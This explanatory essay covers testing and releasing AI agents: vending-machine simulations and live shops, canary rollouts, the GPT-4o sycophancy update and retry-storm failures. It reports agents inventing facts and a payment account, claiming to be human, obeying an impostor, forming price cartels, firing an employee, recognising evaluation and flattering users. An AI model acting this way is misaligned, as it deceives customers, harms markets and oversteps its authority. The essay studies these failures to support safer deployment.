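*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the agent-testing startup Andon Labs, gives a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agent finds products, e-mails wholesalers, sets prices and has the machine restocked. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using facts about real companies. The simulated customers can't speak, and a formula determines what they buy, starting from a basic level of sales for each product and adjusting for price, weekday, month, weather and chance.

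Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Most failures began when an agent read that a delivery was due on a certain day, tried to restock that morning before the goods had arrived, and concluded that something had gone badly wrong. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, then wrote to the FBI to report a $2 fee as a cybercrime.

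Anthropic presents *Project Vend* as the next step after this simulation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The customers were employees, who wrote to the agent on Slack. The trial was still partly simulated, since Andon Labs' staff played the wholesalers and the agent's e-mails never left the experiment. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discount codes to anyone who pressed for them, and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. For two days it also claimed to be a person and said it would wear a blue blazer to deliver goods.

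Andon Labs extended the trial to seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related companies. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), more than 500 people used them and sales passed $14,000, but no agent made a meaningful profit. One agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Another time, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The purchase failed only because it needed human approval.

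The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London using Claude Sonnet 4, and later 4.5, with better tools. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic also added a manager agent based on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents wrote to each other until morning about "eternal transcendence". Neither objected when an engineer proposed fixing the price of a large onion purchase months ahead, a kind of contract that US law has banned since 1958. A human colleague caught the error. This is a small live example of the problem with agents that share a model, since one is a poor check on another if both have the same blind spots.

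The table also includes findings from later versions of the simulation and later shops.

| Failure | Simulated business | Real shops |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Yes, such as competing quotes that did not exist | Yes, such as the payment account |
| Alarm that feeds on itself | Yes, such as the letter to the FBI | Yes, such as a manager agent's "nuclear" payment crisis |
| Collapse after misreading a delivery date | Yes, in several models | None reported |
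| Price-fixing between rival agents | Yes, in the multi-agent version | None reported; the shops had no rival agents |
| Giving in to customers who haggle | Impossible in the original version | Yes, repeatedly |
| Obeying an impostor | None reported | Yes |
| Too few customers | Unlikely, because the formula supplies them | Yes, in one store |

Haggling was the most expensive failure in the real shops, but the original simulation could not have revealed it because the simulated customers had no way to ask for a discount. The live trial, in turn, may have missed the delivery failure seen in simulation because Andon Labs' staff restocked the real shop and answered the agent's questions, which could have stopped a small confusion from growing.

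The live trials were also distorted, because employees of AI companies tried to trick the agents several times a day. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but most vending machine customers don't behave this way. Anthropic's staff eventually grew bored, so the company handed the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that the reporters talked it into giving away its whole stock.

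### Newer models, price cartels and real stores

Andon Labs used what it learned from the machines to revise the simulation. In the revised version, *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance after a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that Andon Labs thinks a skilled human could make about $63,000.

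A multi-agent version, the Arena, puts several agents' vending machines at the same location and lets the agents e-mail one another. In July 2026 Andon Labs ran it with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but pseudonyms hid which model was which. All of them bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, citing TechCrunch). Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing might break US competition law, but later moved towards similar deals. In the round that TechFeed describes, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi with $3,200.

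Opus 5 refunded its customers too little, a total of $8.54 over six simulated runs, while the agents in the real shops gave away far too much. The difference could come from the models, which are more than a year apart, from the instructions, since the Arena scores agents only on money, or from the customers, since a colleague on Slack can keep pleading. Nobody can tell which of these matters most without a trial of Opus 5 in a real shop under the same instructions. Until then, an operator who relied on either result alone could guard against the wrong error.

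Andon Labs has since moved on to larger real businesses. Its San Francisco store, Andon Market, opened in April 2026, and by September it had few customers and was losing money. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes how the store's AI manager dismissed an employee in August. The vending simulation could not have shown this because it has no staff. A café in Stockholm that Andon Labs handed to another agent had a much better start, according to *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026). Live trials like these are hard to interpret because each shop is a single run, so location, season and luck may explain the difference as much as the agent does.

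### What a simulated failure proves

A simulated failure shows that a mechanism is possible. Opus 5 and Sol really did write those e-mails and set those prices, so an operator can no longer assume that such agents will compete honestly when left alone. How often it will happen in the world is a separate matter. If s stands for a type of setting, then

P(failure) = Σ P(failure | s) × P(s),

summed over all the settings in which the agent will work. A simulation estimates the first factor for the few settings that the tester built and says nothing about the second, which is how common each setting is.

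Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate in those simulations is about 43% to 95%. The rate among real shops depends on how many have rival agents, a private channel between those agents, an instruction to care only about profit, and no oversight. Most shops today probably lack at least one of these.

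Evaluation awareness also limits these results. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models recognized they were in a simulation, so an agent that broke a truce there might keep one in a real market. Andon Labs' co-founder doubts that models distinguish simulation from reality as reliably as people do. Until someone tests this, simulated cartels are a good reason to restrict private channels between pricing agents, but they can't reliably predict future prices.

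A clean result is weaker still. The agents in one simulated market influence one another, so a run with 400 agents counts as one observation of the market, not as 400. If a failure appears in none of n independent runs, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that it occurs in fewer than

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

of such runs. For five runs, the usual number in the studies above, that limit is 45%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 clean runs. Even that limit applies only to the simulated world.

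### Ranking designs and finding thresholds

A defender of simulation can reply that operators often need to know which of two designs is safer, or how many agents a system can handle, rather than the true rate. If a simulation makes every agent look twice as reckless as it would be in the world, it still shows which design is safer.

Microsoft's team compared search tools using the same customers and restaurants, which would be impossible in a live market. The advantage of showing three good matches is large enough to hold even if the simulation is fairly inaccurate. Simulations also show trade-offs between goals. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than its predecessors, and found no deception, but the model also earned less. An operator who ranked models by profit alone would have chosen one that behaved worse. Simple rules are also a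 useful comparison. In *AutoVend* (2026), which simulates a network of vending machines with a shared warehouse, four of the five language-model agents did worse than a fixed rule for ordering stock.

Simulated rankings are reliable only when the gap between scores is clear. Opus 5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by $245 on Vending-Bench 2, but the published margins of error are $2,094 and $1,181, so five more runs could easily reverse their order. A ranking can also be badly wrong when the simulation omits the behaviour that a design guards against. One of the most effective changes in Project Vend was to make the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. If simulated customers never asked for quotes, that rule would have seemed to add work without any benefit.

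Thresholds found in simulation also carry over only partly. In Vending-Bench, raising the daily fee from $2 to $5 ended every run with GPT-4o mini before day 100. Some fee will always be too high to sustain, but how high depends on how fast the simulated customers buy. *Magentic Marketplace* can't yet show at what share of adoption the race for speed would begin, because every experiment used a market made up entirely of agents. Bansal and colleagues leave markets that mix people and agents to future work.

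When a threshold is uncertain, an operator can vary the assumptions behind it and see how far it moves. In the earlier example of a shared pool of credits, the limit of 111 agents assumed that each uses 90 credits a day. If real agents use 120, the pool supports only 83. The simulation shows how the limit depends on use per agent, and a small live release can then measure that use long before there are 83 agents.

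## Shadow running, canaries and gradual ramps

A live release tests an agent against real behaviour instead of a simulation's assumptions, but its failures affect real people. Operators of large websites developed a procedure for limiting how many people are affected, and it is usually the starting point for releasing agents too.

### From copied requests to full release

A hypothetical online shop is replacing its refund agent, which handles 100,000 conversations a day. The shop first freezes the new version and writes down the pass criteria, so that nobody can change them after seeing the results. Besides code, the frozen version has to include the prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies, which the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists as parts of an agent release. The shop then goes through four stages.

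| Stage | What the shop compares | It continues if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The new agent's draft replies and the old agent's real ones | It can explain the differences | It fixes the agent and repeats; no customer has seen anything |
| Canary at 1% | The new agent and a matched control | No check is clearly worse | It returns the 1% to the old agent and reviews refunds already paid |
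| Ramp to 5%, 25% and 50% | The same, plus slower measures such as complaints | Every measure stays within its limit | It holds the share if the result is unclear, and rolls back if it is bad |
| Full release | The new agent's figures, its predecessor's and fixed limits | Nothing drifts out of range | It switches all traffic back to the old version |

During shadow running, the customer always replies to the old agent, so the comparison is sound for only one turn at a time, as in OpenAI's replays. The shop also has to disconnect the new agent's refund tool, or it may refund customers twice. Google points out that sharing a cache, a store of recent answers, makes the new version look faster than it would be alone, because each version finds answers that the other has just fetched.

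The canary is the first stage at which the new agent's actions take effect. Comparing its figures with earlier ones is risky because usage changes over time. A canary that starts on a Monday, for instance, would be compared with weekend traffic. Comparing it with the rest of the service at the same moment is better, but servers that have run for weeks have full caches, while the canary's are empty. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, therefore recommend starting a fresh copy of the old version alongside the canary, with the same number of machines and the same type and amount of traffic. Any remaining difference comes from the new version or from chance.

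Operators must also count failures separately for each version. In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The error rate for the whole service is 1%, which can look like ordinary noise, but comparing the versions makes the fault obvious.

Google automates the comparison between canary and control. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a system that was already evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The release tool specifies the canary, the control and a time range, and receives PASS, FAIL or, if the monitoring data is unavailable, NONE. The system runs separate checks, for example on crash rates, and one failed check normally fails the release. A PASS means that the canary is not meaningfully worse than the control, so a bad canary that also harms the control can still pass. Google therefore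 recommends fixed limits as well.

During a ramp, the operator raises the share of traffic sent to the new version and adds measures. Google advises relying on unmistakable signs such as crashes while the share is small, and adding less clear-cut ones as it grows. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank did this with ten versions of its card-delivery agent, each starting at 1% of traffic. The bank watched customer satisfaction, errors, transfers to human staff and the share of customers who needed no human.

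Full release leaves no control group, so operators can only compare results over time, with the weakness already described. They still need these comparisons because, as *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) notes, no recorded traffic fully matches live traffic, so production is the final test. Some operators keep the old version running beside the new one so they can roll back by redirecting traffic, but this takes twice as many machines.

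### Size, duration and metrics

The number of sessions a canary observes is

n = p × r × T,

where p is the exposure share, r is the number of sessions per hour across the whole service, and T is the observation window. The shop can collect 1,000 conversations by giving the new agent 1% of traffic for a day or 24% for an hour. For a recurring fault, both give about the same evidence and harm about the same number of customers.

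A short canary on a large share of traffic and a long canary on a small share catch different failures. Performance defects usually appear under heavy load, so an hour at night may miss what a full day would catch. Complaints take days to arrive, whatever the share of traffic. A 24% canary shows more of the new agent's effect on shared systems than a smaller one, but if the agent is badly broken, about a quarter of customers encounter it before anyone can react. The release schedule also limits how long a canary can run. A team that releases daily can't watch each version for a week, and Google strongly advises against running several canaries at once because their effects get mixed up.

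Adding metrics helps the operator notice more kinds of failure, but also produces more false alarms. If twelve independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of the time, a harmless release fails at least one 46% of the time. Google suggests using at most a dozen metrics. Davidovič and Beyer found that a few key metrics usually work much better than many weak ones. They also found that good metrics, which stay steady while the system is healthy and change sharply when something goes wrong, are rare.

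Metrics also affect how long a canary has to run. Google's analysis service needs at least five minutes of data. Davidovich and Chamley ask for 50 readings per metric, which takes more than four hours if the monitoring system records one every five minutes.

False alarms do lasting damage because people stop believing the verdicts. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which staff ignored a failed canary and shipped a broken release. Their system also learns which failures are normal for a given program, so it eventually stops flagging a dangerous release if someone keeps retrying it.

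How much canaries help is hard to establish. Waze, the navigation company, estimated that they can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users notice. The estimate dates from about 2018 and concerns ordinary software. Davidovich and Chamley, who report it, don't explain how Waze arrived at it. At Google, changes to programs or their settings trigger most incidents. If the same was true at Waze, many bad changes got through its canaries.

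Google's team struggled to put a value on its system, since nobody knows how bad a prevented outage would have been. The team considered deliberately ignoring some "fail" verdicts, but expected that even this would not give a clear answer. Instead, it chose to study large outages that the system could have stopped with one more feature. Davidovič and Beyer believe that the system has prevented hundreds of serious outages, and they note that groups without it have noticeably more of them. Those groups may also be less careful in other ways.

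### How many clean sessions are enough

The 95% upper bound used earlier for clean simulation runs also applies to live sessions. It is the failure rate q at which n independent sessions would all go well only 5% of the time:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n.

To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure. A 1% canary takes thirty days to collect them, and a 5% canary takes six. After one day at 1%, the shop can rule out only rates above 0.3%, which at full release would mean 300 failures a day. If one failure occurs in n conversations, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the shop needs about 47,000 conversations to rule out the same 1 in 10,000 rate.

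The rule assumes that the operator notices every failure. If it notices only half of them, it needs twice as many sessions. The sessions must also be independent, and often they aren't. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) warns that treating several cases from one user as independent understates the uncertainty. If 30,000 conversations come from 3,000 customers, and whether the agent fails depends mostly on the customer, the shop has closer to 3,000 independent observations and can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000.

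The effective sample is much smaller still when failures are synchronised. Suppose a failure occurs only when something affects every conversation that day, such as an outage at the payment company. A week without failures then counts as seven observations, however many conversations it contained. The exact upper bound for n = 7 is 35%, so the failure could still occur on about one day in three.

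Many failures also happen with the old version, so the operator has to detect an increase in their rate. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching the change, the standard sample-size formula gives about 7,700 sessions in each group to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 163,000, which the shop's 1% canary would need more than five months to collect. A small canary can catch large faults quickly, but a clean result doesn't rule out a slight deterioration.

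### Why repeated looks need a different test

Engineers usually check results as they come in, rather than wait thirty days to learn that an agent is broken. But an ordinary significance test is designed for a single look, at a sample size chosen in advance. Each further look is another chance for random variation to cross the significance threshold, so an engineer who uses a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and stops at the first crossing will reject more than 5% of harmless releases.

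In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms at Netflix. They simulated 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical, and ran a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two standard tests, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney, raised 64 and 57 false alarms respectively. A *sequential test*, designed for continuous monitoring, raised none.

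A sequential test works by demanding stronger evidence at every look, so that the chance of a false alarm at any point, added up over the whole canary, stays below 5%. The Netflix version draws a band of uncertainty around each group's measurements and raises an alarm when the bands separate. For a single look at n observations, with a false-alarm rate of α, the band extends

√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

on either side of the observed distribution. For unlimited looks, it extends

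0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n).

With 1,000 observations and α = 0.05, the sequential confidence band extends 8.7 percentage points on either side of the estimate, compared with 4.3 for a fixed-sample band. Because the sequential band is about twice as wide, it needs about four times as much data to detect a borderline difference. Large faults still show up quickly. In one real canary, the test detected slower video starts after 65 seconds, and in another it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing. Netflix's previous method would have needed at least 30 minutes.

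The same method can show that a canary has found no difference large enough to matter. The operator sets a limit in advance, below which a difference is too small to matter, and stops the canary once the whole confidence band for the difference between the groups lies within that limit. The operator can then say with 95% confidence that any difference in the measured quantity is smaller than the limit.

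Retrying a release causes the same problem as repeated looks. An agent that fails once in 10,000 sessions has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. If the team restarts the count after each failure, the agent has a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts, even if nobody has fixed anything. Testing many different versions has a similar effect, because a bad one will eventually pass by chance. Lonkar's remedy is to divide one error allowance among all the versions ever tested. With 5% in total, the first version gets about 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%, so each version needs stronger evidence to pass than the one before.

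### Long tasks, lasting actions and borrowed models

A coding agent may work for days, whereas a web request finishes in seconds. For slow systems, Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one complete unit of work takes. Even that may be too short for agents, since quick tasks finish first and so early results over-represent easy work.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a fault of this kind in the company's coding agent. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug caused the reasoning to be cleared again at every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic staff.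 A canary lasting less than an hour could not have included any affected session. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

Two other changes hurt quality in the same weeks. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and the other added an instruction to write less. Each affected different users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a vague general decline that was hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. Agents can also work around damage, which hides it. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation of why its tests missed an earlier set of bugs: "in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A canary that counts only completed tasks would also miss mistakes from which the agent recovers.

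Rollback is also less complete for agents, because restoring the old version doesn't recall an e-mail or recover a payment. Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before the canary starts and preparing remedies for the rest, such as correcting transactions. He would limit the canary's tools, data and spending as well as its traffic. The refund agent might begin with refunds under $20, or with a human approving each one. Such limits reduce the harm, but the evidence then covers only the limited agent, so a month of clean results with human approval is little evidence of how the agent will act without it.

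An agent may also repeat an action when it can't tell whether the first attempt worked. Nubank builds its tools so that a repeated request has no further effect. For example, a second request to replace a card doesn't send a second card.

An agent's memory complicates both rolling back a canary and comparing it with the old agent. If the new agent wrongly notes that a customer may have unlimited refunds, the old agent can read that note after a rollback and act on it. The shop can restore a copy of the memory from before the canary, but then it also loses correct entries made since, such as a new address. During the canary, a customer who talks to the new agent on Monday and the old one on Tuesday can carry the new agent's effects into the old agent's results, so it is safer to assign each customer to one agent than to assign each conversation separately. Lonkar adds that a canary must not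 rewrite its own instructions, because the operator would then be monitoring a version that was never tested.

Many operators also rent their model from a supplier. If the supplier changes the model, the canary and the control change together, so comparing them won't reveal the change. Anthropic's faults reached products built with its Agent SDK, a toolkit for making agents, even though the products' developers had changed nothing. An operator can ask for a fixed model version, where the supplier offers one, and keep absolute limits on its metrics.

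Even a planned switch to a better model can break an agent. When Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up the customer's data before replying. No instruction required the lookup, but GPT-4.1 had done it anyway. Adding one instruction fixed the problem, and the GPT-5 version then did better with real customers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Every calculation above assumes that the operator counts the failures, but nobody was counting *sycophancy* when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic in that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

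OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a sycophantic model update came to be released. Offline test results in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns suggested that they liked the model.

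The warnings came from experienced staff who try out each model by hand. Some said this model's behaviour felt slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but none specifically mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but no release test measured it. The company had to weigh good figures against vague unease, and it relied on the figures.

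The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid new faults. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

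A larger or longer A/B test with the same metrics would probably not have helped. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so sycophancy improved the scores meant to detect faults. The test also wasn't independent of the training, because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added these ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI thinks this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

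A simulation by Lonkar shows that collecting more data does little to help when the measure is biased. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns proposed ten changes to an agent, about half of them harmful, and an automatic grader overrated every change. A rule based on the grader's scores accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 campaigns, whether each change had 5,000 observations or 80,000. When the grader was checked against a more reliable reference, no campaign accepted a harmful change, but with 5,000 observations per change this stricter rule also rejected about a third of the good ones. Lonkar built the bias into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

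OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planning a trial phase for volunteers. It also committed to blocking releases over poor behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. That rule would have stopped this update, but it could also stop many harmless ones, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers' concerns turn out to be unfounded. A less drastic response to such concerns would be to hold steady the share of users who get the update, ask the testers for examples of what bothers them, and count how often the same behaviour occurs in the canary and control groups.

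## Why a small live share can hide a failure of the whole

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update after measuring the wrong things, but a canary can mislead even an operator that measures the right ones. Comparing a canary with its control shows how the two versions differ while almost everyone still runs the old one. Some failures depend on how many others run the new version, and full deployment changes that number.

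### Direct effects and spillovers

Let Y(v, p) be the average outcome for someone who runs version v when a share p of the population runs the new version. The old version is v = 0 and the new one is v = 1. The outcome can be anything the operator cares about, such as the percentage of requests that fail. Before full deployment, the operator wants to know how a world in which everyone runs the new version differs from one in which nobody does:

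total effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0).

Adding and subtracting Y(0, 1) splits this into two parts:

total effect = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)].

The first bracket is the *direct effect*, the effect on one person of switching to the new version when everyone else already runs it. The second is the *spillover*, the effect on a person who keeps the old version when everyone else switches. Jones (2014) uses this split in *Potential Pilot Problems* to analyse stock market experiments.

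A 1% canary measures Y(1, 0.01) − Y(0, 0.01), the direct effect when hardly anyone else has switched, which is neither of the bracketed terms. An operator who treats that number as the total effect is assuming that the direct effect is the same at 1% as at 100% and that the spillover is zero. Comparing the canary with its control can't confirm either assumption.

The standard example of a spillover comes from a deworming programme in Kenya. Children who took the drug infected fewer neighbours, so untreated children in the same villages became healthier too. Comparing the two groups therefore understated how well the drug worked. Likewise, comparing a canary with its control understates any harm that reaches both through a shared database.

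A ramp gives some protection, because the operator can watch the control group's metrics as the new version's share, p, rises. If the share of requests that fail for users of the old version climbs from 1% to 1.2% to 2%, the new version may well be the cause. But other things also change during those weeks, and some spillovers don't appear until p crosses a threshold.

### A service that cannot recover

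Suppose 10,000 purchasing agents together send 800 requests a second to a wholesaler's price service that can handle 1,000. The old version of the agent gives up when a request fails, while the new version retries up to three times.

On an ordinary day almost no requests fail, so the load stays near 800 however many agents run the new version. The canary will probably look better than its control. If one attempt in a hundred fails at random, the old agents lose 1% of their requests and the new ones lose one in 100 million. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Brooker draws on his work as an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) to warn that adding retries lowers the everyday error rate but can also turn a small outage into a lasting storm of retries.

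Now suppose that the service goes down for a minute. Requests pile up, and when the service returns it works through them in order. By the time it answers each one, the agent has stopped waiting. So nearly every attempt fails, even though the service is working at full speed. An old agent still makes one attempt per request, but a new one makes four, and the load becomes

800 × [(1 − p) + 4p] = 800 × (1 + 3p).

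If this is below 1,000, the queue shrinks and the service recovers; otherwise, above 1,000, the queue keeps growing even after the outage ends. The boundary is at 1 + 3p = 1.25, so p = 1/12, or about 8.3%.

| Share on the new version | Load on an ordinary day | Load while nearly every attempt fails | After a one-minute outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 800 | Recovers in about 4 minutes |
| 1% | 800 | 824 | Recovers in about 5 minutes |
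| 5% | 800 | 920 | Recovers in about 12 minutes |
| 10% | 800 | 1,040 | Stays down |
| 100% | 800 | 3,200 | Stays down |

In a 10% canary, only 1,000 of the 10,000 agents run the new version, but the service stays down for all 10,000. Operators keep canaries small to limit the damage, but this may not work when agents depend on a shared service.

Nearly every request fails in both groups, so only a fixed limit on failures would flag the canary. A rollback would then work because it brings the load back to 800, but after an hour at 1,040 the service would need about another 17 minutes to clear the queue.

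All this requires an outage to happen while the operator is watching. If outages arrive at random, once every 30 days on average, the chance of seeing at least one in an observation window of T days is

1 − e^(−T/30).

The chance of at least one outage is about 3% in a day and 21% in a week. The operator would need to watch for about 90 days to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Suppose the operator instead raises the live share through 1%, 5%, 25% and 50%, with one day at each. An outage on either of the first two days would do no lasting harm, so only the last two days could reveal the problem. The chance of an outage on those days is about 6%, so the operator reaches full release without a warning about 94% of the time. The first outage after that takes the service down, and it has a 63% chance of coming within 30 days.

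### Metastable failures in practice

The wholesaler is invented, but large software companies have had many failures of this type. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports for *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, which describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. One of these happened inside Twitter, and they studied it with the company's own data. Retries kept more than half of the publicly reported failures going. The longest, at IBM, lasted over three days.

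These cases don't show how often ordinary systems fail this way, because the researchers searched for the pattern in reports of outages serious enough to be published, and marked some cases as only plausible. Metastable failures did, however, cause at least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade, which is a more useful measure of frequency. The incidents also predate today's AI agents, but the mechanism requires only clients that respond to failure by creating more work, as an agent does when it keeps trying until it finishes its task.

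About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a faulty change of settings, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load. Nearly half of the incidents had more than one trigger. Short stages are therefore even less informative, since a stage may have to coincide with two unusual events at once to reveal a failure.

Huang and colleagues also prove a general version of the 1/12 calculation. A system cannot get stuck if

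normal load < normal capacity / A,

where A is the largest factor by which a failure can multiply the load or divide the capacity. In the wholesaler's case A is 1 + 3p, so at full adoption the service is safe only with a normal load below 250. If agents may retry without limit, no load is safe.

Companies often run above the safe load on purpose, because staying below it is expensive. In one example from the paper, a database can handle 300 requests a second on its own, or 3,000 with a cache that answers 90% of them. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

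The boundary between recovery and collapse can be very sharp. In one experiment, a database ran on three servers under a steady load of about 6,200 requests a second, and clients could retry up to four times. The database recovered after the main server lost 78% of its processing power for ten seconds, but not after it lost 80%. In that case, the rate of successful requests stayed about 90% below normal. When the 80% loss lasted nine seconds instead of ten, the database recovered. So a canary's recovery from a real outage doesn't show that it would recover from a slightly worse one.

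*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces such collapses to cycles among components that are each stable alone. A client retries to get its request completed, a server answers everything in its queue to clear it, and each response makes the other's problem worse. This parallels the point that safe agents can form an unsafe system, and it suggests looking for a cure in how the parts interact. In the paper's model of a retry storm, the failure disappears if clients wait longer after each failed attempt, or if the server handles first attempts before retries.

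Such a design change can be more useful than a long canary. If the wholesaler's agents were limited to one retry for every five requests, the load during a failure would never exceed 960, and the service would recover at any p. But this guarantee covers only this mechanism. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept swinging up and down. A monitor that checked only for overload could have missed it.

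### Spillovers that changed direction

A stock-market experiment shows that the spillover from a partial rollout can have the opposite sign to the spillover from completing it. A short seller sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less. Under the New York Stock Exchange's *uptick rule*, short sellers could sell only above the last sale price, or at that price if the most recent price change had been upward. In May 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, suspended the rule for a third of the stocks in the Russell 3000 index, chosen essentially at random. In July 2007 it abolished the rule for all stocks.

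In *Potential pilot problems*, Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2019) compared the 20 trading days before each step with the 20 after it. They measured how aggressively short sellers traded by the spread they paid, in hundredths of a percent of the share price. A higher figure means short sellers more often accepted the price on offer instead of waiting for a better one.

| Step | Direct effect | Spillover | Total |
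|---|---|---|---|
| 2005: none to a third of stocks | +3.5 | −1.6 | +1.9 |
| 2007: a third to all stocks | +2.7 | +1.1 | +3.8 |

The spillover in 2005 is the change in stocks that remained under the rule. In 2007 it is the change in the pilot stocks, which had already been free of the rule for two years and so should not have changed. A standard comparison of the two groups captures only the direct effect, so it would have overstated the total effect by about 80% in 2005 and understated it by 29% in 2007.

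On another measure, the share of short-sale orders priced to trade immediately, the direct effect in 2007 was 0.4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. But the spillover was 4 points. An analyst who relied on the standard comparison would have concluded that the change had no effect.

The likely explanation is that short sellers had different options at each step. When a third of the stocks were exempt from the rule, short sellers moved their business to those stocks from the restricted ones. Once every stock was exempt, they could short an entire index, which is profitable when a contract on the index is cheap compared with its shares. That strategy was hard to use while two-thirds of stocks were under the rule, so the pilot couldn't have shown how common it would become. Short selling in the two groups moved together less closely after 2005 and more closely after 2007,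 which fits this explanation, though Boehmer and colleagues say they can't be sure of it.

The spillover figures are less certain than the direct effects because they come from comparing the same stocks before and after, so anything else that changed in those weeks could distort them. Adjusting for market conditions lowers the 2007 spillover from 1.1 to 0.8, and the spillover for the overall amount of short selling is no longer statistically detectable. Not every market-wide change has spillovers. Jones found no sign of any when the SEC banned short selling of certain stocks in 2008.

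### Software that raises prices only when rivals use it too

In the German petrol market, a small trial of pricing software would have misled an operator even if it had not affected the stations that kept their old way of pricing. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) studied prices at every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. In markets with two stations, average margins did not change when only one station adopted the software, but rose by about 38% when both did. Margins did not change significantly at stations with no local competitor.

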